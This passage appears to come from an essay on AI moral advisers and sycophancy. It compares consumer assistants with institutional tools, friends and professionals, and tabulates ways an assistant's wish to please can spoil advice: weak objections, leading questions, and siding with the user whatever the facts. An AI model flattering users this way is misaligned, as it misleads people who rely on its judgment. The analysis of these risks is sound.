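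Developers may have less incentive to make an AI adviser flattering when they build it for an institution rather than for consumers. *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* (Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, 2021) proposes using AI to reduce ignorance, confusion and bias in moral judgments, with the allocation of donor kidneys as its test case. A hospital that bought such a system would want decisions it could defend to patients, and would gain little from being told that it was right.

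Other philosophers want an AI that makes people think harder instead of working out the answer for them. *AI as IA* (2025) contrasts Giubilini and Savulescu's adviser with Lara and Deckers's proposed Socratic partner, which questions the user. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues explain that Landes and colleagues distinguish moral authorities from "inspiration machines", which develop the user's own ability to reason.

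Users of a commercial assistant can judge an objection for themselves. Someone who reads "your friend may have taken your absence as the end of the friendship" can ask whether that is likely, whatever the company's motives. A bare "you were right" gives them nothing to examine, so they have to trust the source. The market does little to ensure that the source is trustworthy, because moral advice is a credence good, one whose quality buyers can't easily judge even after they receive it.

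| What the user asks for | How a wish to please can spoil it | How much the user must trust the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Objections to their view | The assistant picks weak ones | Little |
| The absent person's side | It makes that person's case sound petty | Some |
| Questions to think about | It asks leading ones, such as "Did she ever consider your feelings?" | Some |
| Their own principles applied to the case | It chooses the interpretation that suits them | A lot |
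| A verdict on them or on someone else | It sides with them whatever the facts | Almost completely |

A user who asks an assistant for the strongest case against them will be disappointed by a weak one, so a high rating is more likely to reflect a good argument. But the user may not notice that the objections are weak, and may come away thinking they have considered the other side properly. If the question concerns a quarrel with another person, the user can guard against this by describing it in the third person, without saying which person they are, and asking for the best case for each.

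Assistants can do this better for public questions than for private ones. People have published many arguments against eating meat, and a model has probably learned from most of them, but only the friend knows why the missed wedding hurt. In *Who's in Charge?*, potentially distorted beliefs were most often about other people's thoughts and feelings. An assistant's account of the friend's feelings is therefore best used as a list of questions for the friend.

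Hohnen-Ford and colleagues describe CONSIDER, a prototype tool meant for public questions such as abortion and immigration. It presents a coherent opposing view to one user at a time, so people can hear it without risking their reputation or friendships. It isn't designed to move users towards the middle, because the researchers think a shift on an opinion scale might reflect only fatigue or deference. Charitable funders, including the Wellcome Trust, supported the work, so the researchers don't need to please paying customers.

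Consumer assistants are becoming more personalised, which may make them worse at presenting unfamiliar views. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues cite Leuenberger's warning that personalised advisers may limit people's moral development by extrapolating from what those people already believe. Leuenberger prefers a general adviser that exposes users to competing views.

The assistant's manner also matters. In *The Art of Midwifery in LLMs*, Wu, Wang and Liu (2026) tested language models with different personas in conversations about six moral scenarios. A persona based on a virtuous role model did best overall, but a Socratic one was better at prompting reflection on existential dilemmas, and a "Guardian Angel" gave better emotional support in medical crises. They argue that an assistant should offer a different perspective at critical moments instead of just accommodating the user.

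### Friends and paid advisers

Friends also have reasons to please. They want to remain friends, and arguing for the other person can look like disloyalty. They also often hear only one side. A therapist in private practice loses income when an offended client leaves. Assistants should therefore be compared with human advisers who have biases of their own.

A friend, though, may know both people in the quarrel and remember that the user told a similar story about someone else last year. Friends also have to live with the consequences of their advice. Someone who encouraged the user to skip the wedding may end up sitting next to the couple at a birthday party. *AI and My Values* similarly argues that people in a relationship are accountable because they are vulnerable to each other, while an AI "risks nothing in the exchange".

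Asking a second friend also helps more than asking a second assistant. If two friends were each as biased as the average assistant in the example above, but made their mistakes independently, agreement from both would raise the chance that the person asking had been right from 50% to 76%. *AI as IA* raises the possibility that people will consult several AI advisers and balance their advice, but assistants tend to share a bias towards the user.

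Professionals have power over the people they advise as well as reasons to please them. Sharma and colleagues point out that a doctor controls a patient's treatment and much of what the patient understands about it. Doctors are therefore trained in ethics and expected to respect patients' choices and act in their interests. A therapist may also see a client for months, long enough to hear facts that complicate the client's first account of a quarrel. OpenAI and Anthropic have published principles that resemble a professional code, but no licensing body can ban an assistant that violates them.

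Some people have no such adviser. Anthropic found users telling Claude that they had turned to AI because they couldn't find or afford a professional. For them, an assistant that lists objections and suggests how the other person might feel may be much better than having nobody to ask. People with friends to ask can use it the same way, since it can argue the other side without seeming disloyal. They could then take the best objections to a friend who knows both people and can say which are true.
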